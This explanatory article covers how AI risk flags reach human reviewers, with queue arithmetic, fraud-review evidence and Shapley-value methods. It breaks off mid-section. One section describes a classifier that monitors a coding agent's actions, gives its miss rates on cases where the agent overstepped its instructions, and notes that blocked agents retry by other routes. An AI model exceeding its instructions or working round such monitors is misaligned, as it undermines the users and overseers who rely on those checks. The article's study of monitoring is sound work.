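# Explaining AI flags to human reviewers: methods, rules and evidence on review time and trust

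## How an automated flag reaches a human reviewer

An automated monitor is a model that scores events, or another system's behaviour, for risk. Banks and shops use monitors to check payments, social networks use them to check posts, and hospitals use them to check patient records. Software companies have begun to use them to check AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A flag is a case that the monitor sends to a person because of its risk score. The reviewer is the person who decides whether the flag is right, such as a fraud analyst, moderator or clinician.

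Many monitors are deep neural networks, whose output depends on a very large number of learned values at once, and the reviewer often gets a score without a reason for it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply that reason. Advocates expect explanations to help reviewers check flags faster, make better decisions and trust the monitor more. These are separate claims, because an explanation could speed up a reviewer's decisions but make them worse, or make the reviewer more confident without improving the decisions.

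### From event to written record

A card payment at an online shop shows the usual path. When the customer pays, the shop's system gathers the addresses, items, device location and card history, and a model turns them into a single score. Fixed thresholds then determine where the payment goes.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes these thresholds at an unnamed large online retailer, using data from autumn 2019. Scores ran from 0 to 1000. The retailer automatically approved every payment scoring under 500, which was 82.1% of transactions, and refused every payment above 617, another 3.2%. Scores from 500 to 617 formed the review band, the range too uncertain for automatic approval or refusal. By subtraction, about 14.7% of transactions fell in this band and went to analysts. The retailer's own rules also picked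 out some payments with scores outside the band, which made up 6.2% of the dataset.

The analyst sees the transaction details and can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a more senior analyst, who may do further research or contact the customer. Escalating is much more likely to produce the right answer, but it takes far more time. If the analyst approves a fraud, the shop loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. If the analyst declines an honest customer, the shop may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. Only about 15% of the payments under review were fraudulent.

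The retailer's model was a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees. The routing would work the same way with a deep network.

The record left after a review varies by industry. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the FFIEC manual that federal bank examiners share, divides US banks' work on detecting money laundering into five components: the alert, the management of alerts, the decision whether to file a suspicious activity report, the filing, and monitoring afterwards. Unlike a filed report, a dismissed alert may leave no record. Examiners look for procedures to document decisions not to file, but according to NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions, the law does not require banks to document those decisions. If a bank keeps no record, nobody can later find out why a reviewer dismissed a flag, and most flags are usually dismissed.

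### When one model flags another

At the retailer, the score is the AI's decision about the payment. In other systems, one model acts and a second model judges the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system in use. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. It used to ask for permission at each risky step. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, makes most of those decisions by allowing or blocking each action.

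Actions that only read or search, and edits inside the project folder, go through without a check. The classifier looks at the rest, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking, and it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on real company traffic. The second stage reconsiders only what the first one blocked, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Adding this stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. In a small sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine cases, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%.

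When the software blocks an action, it normally sends the agent a reason rather than alerting a person, and the agent tries another way. The software stops and hands over to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they run.

A reviewer needs to understand both why the agent attempted the action and why the classifier flagged it, and explaining one does not explain the other. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up some work as permission to overwrite shared history. The evidence a reviewer needs may therefore be in the user's earlier instructions rather than in the action. The engineers also withhold the agent's commentary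 from the classifier so that it cannot influence the classifier's decision, but a human reviewer who reads the commentary is not protected from that influence.

Anthropic argues for the classifier partly on the grounds that people do the same job badly. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so the 13.6% may be too low for careful users on real projects. Refusals were also less common later in sessions, which is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and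 about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, though each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people. Long runs of harmless cases, which make up most review queues, seem to wear down attention.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000,000 events, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Most people would call that a good monitor. The queue looks like this:

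| | Events | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 1% | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, about 8%. The other 9,990 are false positives, flags on cases that were in fact harmless. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless events it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

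$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

When harm is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on *f*, the share of harmless events that the monitor flags. If the monitor caught every harmful event instead of 90%, the share of correct flags would rise only from 8% to 9%. Halving *f* to 0.5% would raise it from 8% to 15%. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 1,100 harmless events.

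Reviewing the 10,890 flags at five minutes each takes about 907 hours, or a forty-hour week for nearly 23 people. The five minutes are an assumption, and real figures are much lower or much higher. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment at the retailer, a case took between 51 and 79 seconds on average, including ten extra minutes for each escalated case. At that pace, the queue would take roughly 155 to 240 hours. Bank investigations take much longer. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, estimates 1.98 hours of work per suspicious activity report. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, the banks' trade groups call that a substantial underestimate because a report also requires investigation, a second review and approvals. If each of the 900 correct flags led to a report, the reports would add 1,782 hours even at FinCEN's estimate.

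An employer can shrink the queue by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more harm. FFIEC has bank examiners check that a bank does not set its volume of alerts solely to suit its existing staff. The alternative is to make each check quicker, which explanations might do. Saving one minute per flag would save about 180 hours. But explanations take time to read, and if each one adds ten seconds without changing anything else, reviewing the queue takes 30 hours longer. Harmless cases are 92% of the work, so most of any time saved would have to come from explanations that help a reviewer see quickly that the monitor is wrong.

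### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability is how far a person can understand the inner workings of a model. An explanation is information that a person receives about why the model gave a particular output. A reviewer can see an explanation on a screen even if nobody understands the model. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper. They say interpretability concerns how a model arrived at an output, and explainability concerns why it produced that output. They add that both are matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

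Some models, called transparent models, are simple enough for their own calculation to serve as the explanation. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts salary by multiplying a person's age by one number and years of schooling by another. Anyone can redo the calculation and see how much age and schooling each contributed. A decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is also transparent. A deep network can't be understood this way, so it is usually explained with a separate calculation made afterward, called a post hoc explanation. Because that calculation is separate, it may not match what the model did.

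Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a model's overall behaviour, for instance that payments score higher when the billing and delivery addresses differ. A local explanation covers one output, for instance that a payment scored 560 mainly because the card was new and the order large. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign global explanations mostly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers asking about their own case. A reviewer with a flag open needs a local explanation, though a global one may help them learn how the monitor generally behaves.

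The literature does not use these words consistently. *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk framework that the US standards institute NIST is revising, reverses the main pair, using "explainability" for "how" and "interpretability" for "why". Rudner and Toner treat the two words as synonyms, as did 7 of the 15 practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), while the rest insisted on a difference. Zhong's *GFGE* (2026) describes the terminology as still unsettled, and *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in the field, reports no consensus even on what counts as an explanation. Anyone who compares a bank's policy with a NIST-based one has to check how each defines the two words.

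### Four outcomes that studies measure

Review time is how long it takes to decide a case. Escalation can hide some of that time, because a reviewer who escalates every hard case looks very fast, so Amarasinghe and colleagues add ten minutes for each escalation. If reviewers escalate 5% of cases, this adds 30 seconds to the average. Speed gets less attention than one might expect. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) observes that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. The list in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) is similar and also omits speed. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, includes a study that treated more time spent with the AI as a sign of interest and satisfaction,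 whereas a fraud department would see the extra time as a drawback.

Correctness is whether the reviewer's final decision was right. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, but it is misleading when most flags are false. In the queue above, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be 92% accurate and would let through all 900 harmful events. Accuracy also treats wrongly refusing a customer and approving a fraud as equally serious errors. Studies of flag review therefore need to report the two kinds of error separately or weight them by the harm they cause.

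Reliance is the behaviour of going along with the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on it. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The rate at which people agree with the model cannot separate the two, because it counts agreement with correct and false flags alike. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants first decided alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. Researchers can then count how many people switched when they were wrong and the model was right, and how many kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong. These measures are better, but they are hard to apply to a review queue, because a working reviewer knows from the start that the monitor has flagged the case and so has no independent first opinion to compare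 with. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

Trust and confidence are attitudes, and researchers mostly measure them by asking people about them. People may say they trust a system because it tends to agree with them, which doesn't show that they can spot its errors. They may also have to rely on a system they distrust. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* lists workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence among the other factors that affect reliance. All of these vary over a reviewer's shift, and a trust questionnaire at the end of an experiment would not measure them.

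## Why a deep-learning flag takes long to check

Suppose a bank flags every account that receives five or more cash deposits of just under $10,000 in a week. A reviewer can read the rule, count the deposits that triggered the flag and cite the rule in the record. The rule may be a poor guide to crime, since a busy restaurant also deposits cash every day, but the reviewer knows why the account was flagged. A flag from a deep network comes with only a score, so the reviewer has no rule to check or cite.

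### Where the reason goes missing

A deep network passes its inputs through layers of calculation, and the effect of each input depends on the values of the others. A reviewer therefore can't read off a fixed effect for each input, as with the salary formula in the previous section. Suppose a new device or a new delivery address alone adds nothing to a payment's score, but the two together add 40 points. Taking away either one would remove all 40, so each seems responsible for the whole amount. Splitting the points 20 and 20 would be a convention, not something the network calculated. Real networks contain far more interactions than this, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can say for certain which combinations of inputs produced a deep network's output. They also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at a time, so a full printout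 of the calculation wouldn't help a reviewer much.

The values inside the network also lack names. The network forms these values, called learned representations, during training, and one of them might respond to a mix of spending pace, shop type and time of day. Researchers can sometimes work out what such a value tracks, but a fraud analyst working through a queue of alerts cannot. Flags from networks that process sequences of events are harder still to check, because the order and timing of events affect the score. A small purchase, a password change and a large transfer might score high in that order and low in another, so no single event explains the flag.

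Even the names of a model's inputs can be hard to understand. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminal money. One of its inputs, `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum`, compares recent money coming in with the account's longer history. An analyst would understand this at once if it were described in plain words. Some of what people call opacity is therefore bad labelling, which a bank can fix without an explanation method.

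### Two questions about one flag

Reviewers check whether a flag is right by using evidence about the payment, post or patient. For example, they might check whether the customer has used the address before, or phone the cardholder. This evidence doesn't explain why the model raised the flag, which is a question about the model itself. A network may flag a payment because of a quirk in its training data, and the payment may still turn out to be fraudulent.

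Some employers organise review so that investigators never need to ask about the model. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a system in which a model closes some alerts and investigators judge the rest without its help. One interviewee said the model was meant to be "completely invisible to investigators", although the investigators had asked to understand it better. The banks in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) think money-laundering investigators need explanations most, and some investigators there do receive the main features behind a flag. But quality-assurance analysts generally judge the model's output.

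A reviewer needs to know what the model based its score on when the score and the evidence disagree. An analyst who finds nothing wrong with a payment that scored 610 must decide whether the model detected something the analyst missed. If the analyst could see that the score depended on a mistyped postcode, they would close the case in seconds. Without that information, the analyst can search the file again, defer to the score or escalate.

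An investigator who closes an alert can record what the account holder did without this knowledge, using only facts about the account. The knowledge is needed to explain decisions that the model made alone. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, alerts that people closed have a written comment, while those that the model closed have only a risk score. One interviewee saw a risk that staff might be unable to explain fully why the model closed some alerts and not others. Similarly, if the system refused a payment automatically, the reviewer who handles the customer's complaint has no earlier human reasoning to consult.

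### A time account

The average time to decide a case, *T*, has five parts:

$$T = t_e + t_x + t_d + t_w + aS$$

Here $t_e$ is the time spent reading the evidence, $t_x$ reading the explanation, $t_d$ resolving any disagreement with the score and $t_w$ writing the record. The last part is the share of cases escalated, *a*, times the senior reviewer's time on each, *S*. An explanation adds $t_x$ to every case. It saves time overall only if the other parts together fall by more than that:

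$$\Delta t_e + \Delta t_d + \Delta t_w + \Delta a \cdot S > t_x$$

where each Δ is a reduction. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements:

| Part of the account | Change per case |
|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | +10 seconds |
| Reading the evidence | −5 seconds |
| Escalation, down from 4% to 3% of cases at 600 seconds each | −6 seconds |
| Total | −1 second |

On the queue of 10,890 flags from the previous section, saving one second per case would save about three of the 907 hours of work. The saving also depends on how far escalation falls. If it fell only to 3.5%, the explanation would add two seconds per case instead of saving one. The front-line reviewer in this example spends five seconds longer on each case, and only the senior reviewer saves time. A manager who timed only the front-line reviewers would conclude that the explanation slowed everyone down.

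How long people spend reading an explanation depends heavily on its format. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. That decision took 1.9 times as long with coloured highlights in the data table as with a bare suggestion, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a paragraph of text, though all three conveyed the same kind of information. People also took only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. When the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, 87% of participants missed it, but the case was easy and the AI had agreed with them, so they had little reason to read closely.

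Fewer escalations save time, but they may also mean that reviewers have become overconfident and now wrongly decide cases that a senior colleague would have got right. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes dividing the time saved per case by the extra errors per case. The tool is worth using only if an error costs less than the resulting amount of work time. For example, if an explanation saves one second per case but lets through one more fraud in every 10,000 cases, it is worth having only if a missed fraud costs less than 10,000 seconds of work, or just under three hours.

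### Explanations as a way to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says that a maze has a path to the exit. A person can check that claim only by solving the maze, but if the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly trace it. Most explanations don't make the answer this easy to verify. A feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score, may show an analyst that a new device counted heavily towards a flag. The analyst can confirm that the device is new, but this doesn't verify the flag, because honest customers also buy new phones.

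Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had produced the same benefit. However, Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, after the results were known. The five successes also come from mazes and question-answering, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. A reviewer deciding whether a payment is fraudulent may need facts that aren't in the file.

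Fok and Weld point out that even the maze allows only one-sided checking, because a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. Similarly, an explanation might lead a reviewer to a stolen-card report that proves fraud, but a weak reason for suspicion doesn't prove that a customer is honest. Since most flags are false, reviewers mostly need help clearing people. An explanation can help when it names a fact whose innocent cause the reviewer can look up, such as a new address for a customer who has just moved.

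Lijo's model of checking supports the emphasis on verification. It describes a worker who checks an AI's draft, knows how often the AI errs and weighs the costs perfectly. Let *q* be the AI's error rate, *κ* the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the cost of fixing it and *c* the cost of missing it. The best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

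whenever *q* is above $q^\dagger$. The share of drafts in which an error slips through is then $q^\dagger$, which doesn't depend on how good the AI is. With Lijo's example values (*κ* = 5 minutes, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600), an AI that errs 10% of the time needs about 12 minutes of checking per draft, and errors survive in 0.85% of drafts. Halving the AI's error rate cuts the checking to about 9 minutes but leaves the 0.85% unchanged, because the worker relaxes. Halving the time it takes to find an error cuts the checking to about 8 minutes and the surviving errors to 0.42%. Explanations that make errors easier to find would thus improve both speed and accuracy, if people behaved like the worker in the model.

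Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reply directly to Fok and Weld. They prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the model's output gives no new information to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Any benefit must therefore come from helping real people use information they have but would otherwise overlook. An explanation can do that without verifying anything. For example, it might warn a reviewer that the model is unreliable on this kind of case. The proof assumes that the person has every input, so a reviewer who sees only part of an account's history could still learn new facts from an explanation.

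Part of this dispute is about which comparison to use. Both papers discuss an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Fok and Weld count its highlighted words as a failure because people with the AI did no better than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues find that the highlights raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over having no explanation. The second comparison is more useful for a bank that must keep a person in the process anyway. However, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so most of the benefit may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

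### Explanations as a saving of effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they gain from a right answer, and follow the AI when checking isn't worth it. On their account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task alone.

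The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Drawing the AI's path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. Giving the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because the list was tedious to follow. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

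For flag review, the theory predicts that explanations will help most on long, difficult cases and least on cases a reviewer can settle at a glance. It also implies that a quota can cancel the benefit of a good explanation, because each check uses up much of a reviewer's time when they have only 60 seconds per case. Later formal work such as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) builds on the same trade-off and finds that a worker's best strategy can change abruptly as costs shift.

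The maze task makes explanations look more useful than they often are, though, because whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, and anyone who looked carefully would catch the error. A fraud model's mistakes are rarely that visible. In Spillner and colleagues' study, which had no such obvious sign of error, participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 73% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They had spent more time on the explanations but were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Effort helps only if the explanation contains something that can reveal an error, so Fok and Weld's theory seems the more basic of the two.

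### Whether opacity is the bottleneck

There is some evidence that review is slow because reviewers can't see the model's reasons. Analysts using the money-mule system told its developers that raw feature attributions took a long time to interpret. After a language model began turning the attributions into short written summaries, analysts reported forming a first view of an alert faster. But the developers give no timings, and the summaries replaced an explanation that was itself slow to read.

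Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, calculated how much of an AI's work on financial documents people would have to check to keep errors within 1%. They would have to check everything if the AI gave only answers, but 49% if it also had to cite sources and state its confidence. The reviewer in this calculation decides which items to skip from the stated confidence, and a monitor's score already ranks flags in much the same way, so the result is not clear evidence that adding explanations to flags would reduce checking.

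The rival view is that alert volume, false positives and missing context delay reviewers more than opacity does. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives an extreme hypothetical example in which written rules produce about 533,000 alerts a day and a machine-learning model set to flag only the most likely cases produces about 255. At 20 minutes per alert and six working hours a day, the rules would require nearly 30,000 analysts, despite being fully transparent, and the model about 14. Because it flags so few cases, the model would also miss much of the laundering.

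Missing context may also slow reviewers down. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a small study of computer-security alerts, participants who received one round of guidance on which details to look at took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187, and their accuracy rose from 65% to 87%. They correctly identified 54% of false alarms with guidance and none without it. The result is tentative because times varied widely between people, and repeated rounds of guidance brought no gain in accuracy and almost none in speed. The guidance resembled an explanation, but of the alert rather than the model's workings. The retailer's fraud analysts asked for something similar in interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues. They wanted reasons they could check against other data, a comparison with their team's past decisions, and everything on one screen. These analysts had already become faster with a bare score than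 with no score, although practice may explain some of that.

On this evidence, false alarms account for more of the time spent on ordinary review than the model's opacity does. In the queue of 10,890 flags, halving the rate of false alarms would remove 4,995 cases and save about 416 hours, while taking a minute off every check would save about 180. Opacity matters more in the minority of cases where a reviewer disputes the score or has to answer for a decision the model made alone. It also matters to developers trying to reduce false alarms, because they need to know what triggers them. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations may be better suited to debugging and audit than to individual decisions.

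## Explaining a flag by scoring its inputs

Feature attributions divide a model's score among its inputs. Most derive from the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who produced them. Here the inputs replace the people and the score replaces the proceeds. The previous section's equal split of 40 points between a new device and a new address follows this rule.

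### Dividing up one score

Suppose a bank's model scores transfers from 0 to 1 and uses only two inputs, whether the payee is new and whether the amount is large:

| | Small amount | Large amount |
|---|---|---|
| Known payee | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| New payee | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A large transfer to a new payee scores 0.80, which is 0.70 more than a small transfer to a known one. To divide the 0.70 between the two inputs, the Shapley method starts from the small transfer and changes one input at a time, in both orders. If the new payee comes first, it adds 0.20 and the large amount then adds 0.50. If the large amount comes first, it adds 0.10 and the new payee then adds 0.60. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 0.40 for the new payee and 0.30 for the large amount, which sum to 0.70.

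With more inputs there are more orders, and the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is input *i*'s share, *F* is the set of all *d* inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only those inputs are present. The square bracket is the change in the score when *i* joins the group. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1), and the fraction is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which the inputs in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

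Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate these values. They also proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the shares and the starting value add up to the score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every group as before. The proof takes *v*(*S*) as given, and there are several ways to define it, so the proof does not establish a single correct set of shares for each flag.

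### What counts as absent

Most models can't score a transfer that has no amount, so the software has to fill the gap with another value, and the shares depend on that value. The calculation above filled gaps from a single comparison case, called a baseline, which was a small transfer to a known payee. The same model and flagged transfer give different shares if the baseline is instead a firm's regular large payment to its landlord, which scores 0.20. The flagged transfer is just as large, so the amount gets a share of zero and the new payee gets the whole rise of 0.60.

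The next table adds the other main variants. It assumes that the bank has 100 past transfers, 70 of them small ones to known payees and 10 in each of the other three combinations, and that the model flags any transfer scoring above 0.25.

| Variant | What replaces an absent input | Score with both absent | Share of new payee | Share of large amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Known payee, small amount | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
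| Fixed baseline | Known payee, large amount | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Marginal | Values from all past transfers | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Conditional | Values from past transfers that match the inputs present | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| Counterfactual | Values from the nearest transfer that would escape the flag | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the counterfactual row, the nearest transfer that would not be flagged is a large one to a known payee, because a small one to a new payee would still score 0.30. The marginal row is the average of the shares measured against each of the 100 past transfers, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this relationship holds in general. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compare eight variants, including these four kinds, in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, and later tested them with fraud analysts. In *The Many Shapley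 Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the number of variants makes the uniqueness result meaningless, because each variant is the unique answer to a different question.

The choice between marginal and conditional values matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses only the amount and ignores the customer's age, but in the bank's records every large transfer came from a customer over 70 and every small one from somebody younger. Knowing the age then reveals the amount, so conditional values give the two inputs equal credit, while marginal values give the age none. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a real model of death risk that did not use body mass index. Conditional values still ranked the index as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood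 pressure, which the model did use.

Crediting an unused input can help an auditor who wants to know whether a model discriminates by age indirectly, but it may mislead a reviewer into checking something that had no effect on the score. The weakness of marginal values is that they mix inputs from different cases, so the model may have to score an account opened last week that has ten years of payment history. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's scores for them may mean little.

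Conditional values are also hard to calculate. Few past transfers will match one of exactly $4,213.87, and the more inputs have to match, the fewer cases remain. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the flagged case is unique in the data, all inputs get equal shares whatever the model does. In their example, a model of diabetes progression, adding a tiny amount of noise to the data caused this. Analysts get round the problem by accepting near matches or by training another model to estimate the missing values, but each remedy adds its own approximation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also relies on an estimate, which it gets from large models already trained on many tables.

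The choice of background data, the past cases that supply replacement values, can also change the explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) explained the same fraudulent card payment against a background of normal payments and then against one of frauds. The ranking of inputs depended on the background for a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, but was more stable for simpler models such as logistic regression. The paper points out that fraud detection has no universal reference like the all-black picture commonly used as a baseline for images. A background of normal payments shows why a payment looks riskier than usual, but an analyst whose whole queue looks riskier than usual might learn more from a comparison with flagged payments that turned out to be harmless.

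### Estimating shares for any model

The formula covers every group of inputs, and *d* inputs form $2^d$ groups. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a fraud dataset with 54 inputs, which form about 18 million billion groups. A computer that scored a million groups per second would need roughly 570 years to explain one flag. Marginal values take even longer, because the model has to score each group once for every case in the background. In practice, software either estimates the shares from a sample of groups or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

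LIME, which is older than SHAP, takes a simpler route. It makes many altered copies of the flagged case, has the model score them, and fits a small, readable model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, *L* measures how far *g* departs from it, π is the weight on closeness and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The simple model is usually linear, so its coefficients serve as the attribution. People call it a local surrogate because it stands in for the original only near the flagged case. LIME's designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, and as a result the shares need not add up to the score. Psychoula and colleagues found large gaps between the surrogate's prediction and the model's own on their fraud data, which they attribute to the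 many inputs that are categories rather than numbers.

Lundberg and Lee found that one particular choice of weights turns this kind of regression into a calculation of Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the complexity penalty and looks for the shares that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

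where *v*(∅) is the score with every input absent and $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of groups of that size. In plain words, the program picks a group of inputs, keeps their real values, replaces the rest and has the model score the result. After doing this for many groups, it fits the set of shares that best predicts all the scores. Very small and very large groups count most, because they come closest to showing what one input does alone or what its removal does. With ten inputs, a group of one has a weight of 0.1 and a group of five a weight of about 0.0014. The empty group and the full group have infinite weight, which forces the shares to add up exactly.

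KernelSHAP works for any model, including one that a bank can reach only through a supplier's interface. But because it samples groups of inputs at random, running it twice on the same flag can give different shares. Chen and colleagues tested ways to reduce this error. On datasets with 10 and 79 inputs, the estimates settled fastest when the program paired each group with the group of all the other inputs. With 280 inputs, methods that took more samples for the inputs with the most variable effects did better. Chen and colleagues warn that a program may stop sampling while the error is still large enough to change the order of the inputs, and that change would matter to a reviewer who sees only the top few.

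*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) does most of the computation in advance, by training a second neural network to output the shares. The training target is KernelSHAP's regression, so the network needs no correct shares to learn from. After training, one pass through this network explains a case. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per case to match FastSHAP's accuracy on data about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies.

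The second network also makes errors. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained similar networks for their eight variants and compared them with long KernelSHAP runs. Averaged over their datasets and models, the networks picked the same top input as KernelSHAP in about 80% of cases for marginal values, 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual values. A bank that uses such a network with marginal values might therefore show the wrong main reason on about one flag in five.

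### Faster methods for decision trees

Tree models allow an exact calculation of the shares, because only the questions on the path to a score can affect whether a case reaches it. TreeSHAP calculates the shares for each path separately and adds them up. One version uses background data to calculate exact marginal values. The other uses no background data. When an input is absent, it follows both branches of any question about that input and weights them by how many training cases took each one. Chen and colleagues consider the result a rough approximation of conditional values. A bank that says only that it uses TreeSHAP has therefore not specified which kind of share its analysts see.

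The exact version previously had to compare every flagged case with every background case. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) shows how to avoid this by grouping the background cases by their answers to the questions in each chain and counting the cases in each group. With 10,890 flags and 1,000 background cases, the program then goes through 11,890 cases instead of 10.89 million pairs. The preparation grows steeply with the depth of the trees, but *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this problem. On a public set of card payments, with trees up to 12 questions deep, the newer program explained a large batch in under two minutes, compared with 58 minutes for the earlier one.

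Other recent programs cut the time further. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports a median speed-up of 3.84 times over standard TreeSHAP on an Intel Xeon processor. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explained one case from a single tree with 256 leaves in 0.41 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card.

### Faster methods for neural networks

A deep network has no separate chains of questions, but it does have gradients. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the score changes as that input changes slightly. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline to the flagged case and adds up the gradients on the way:

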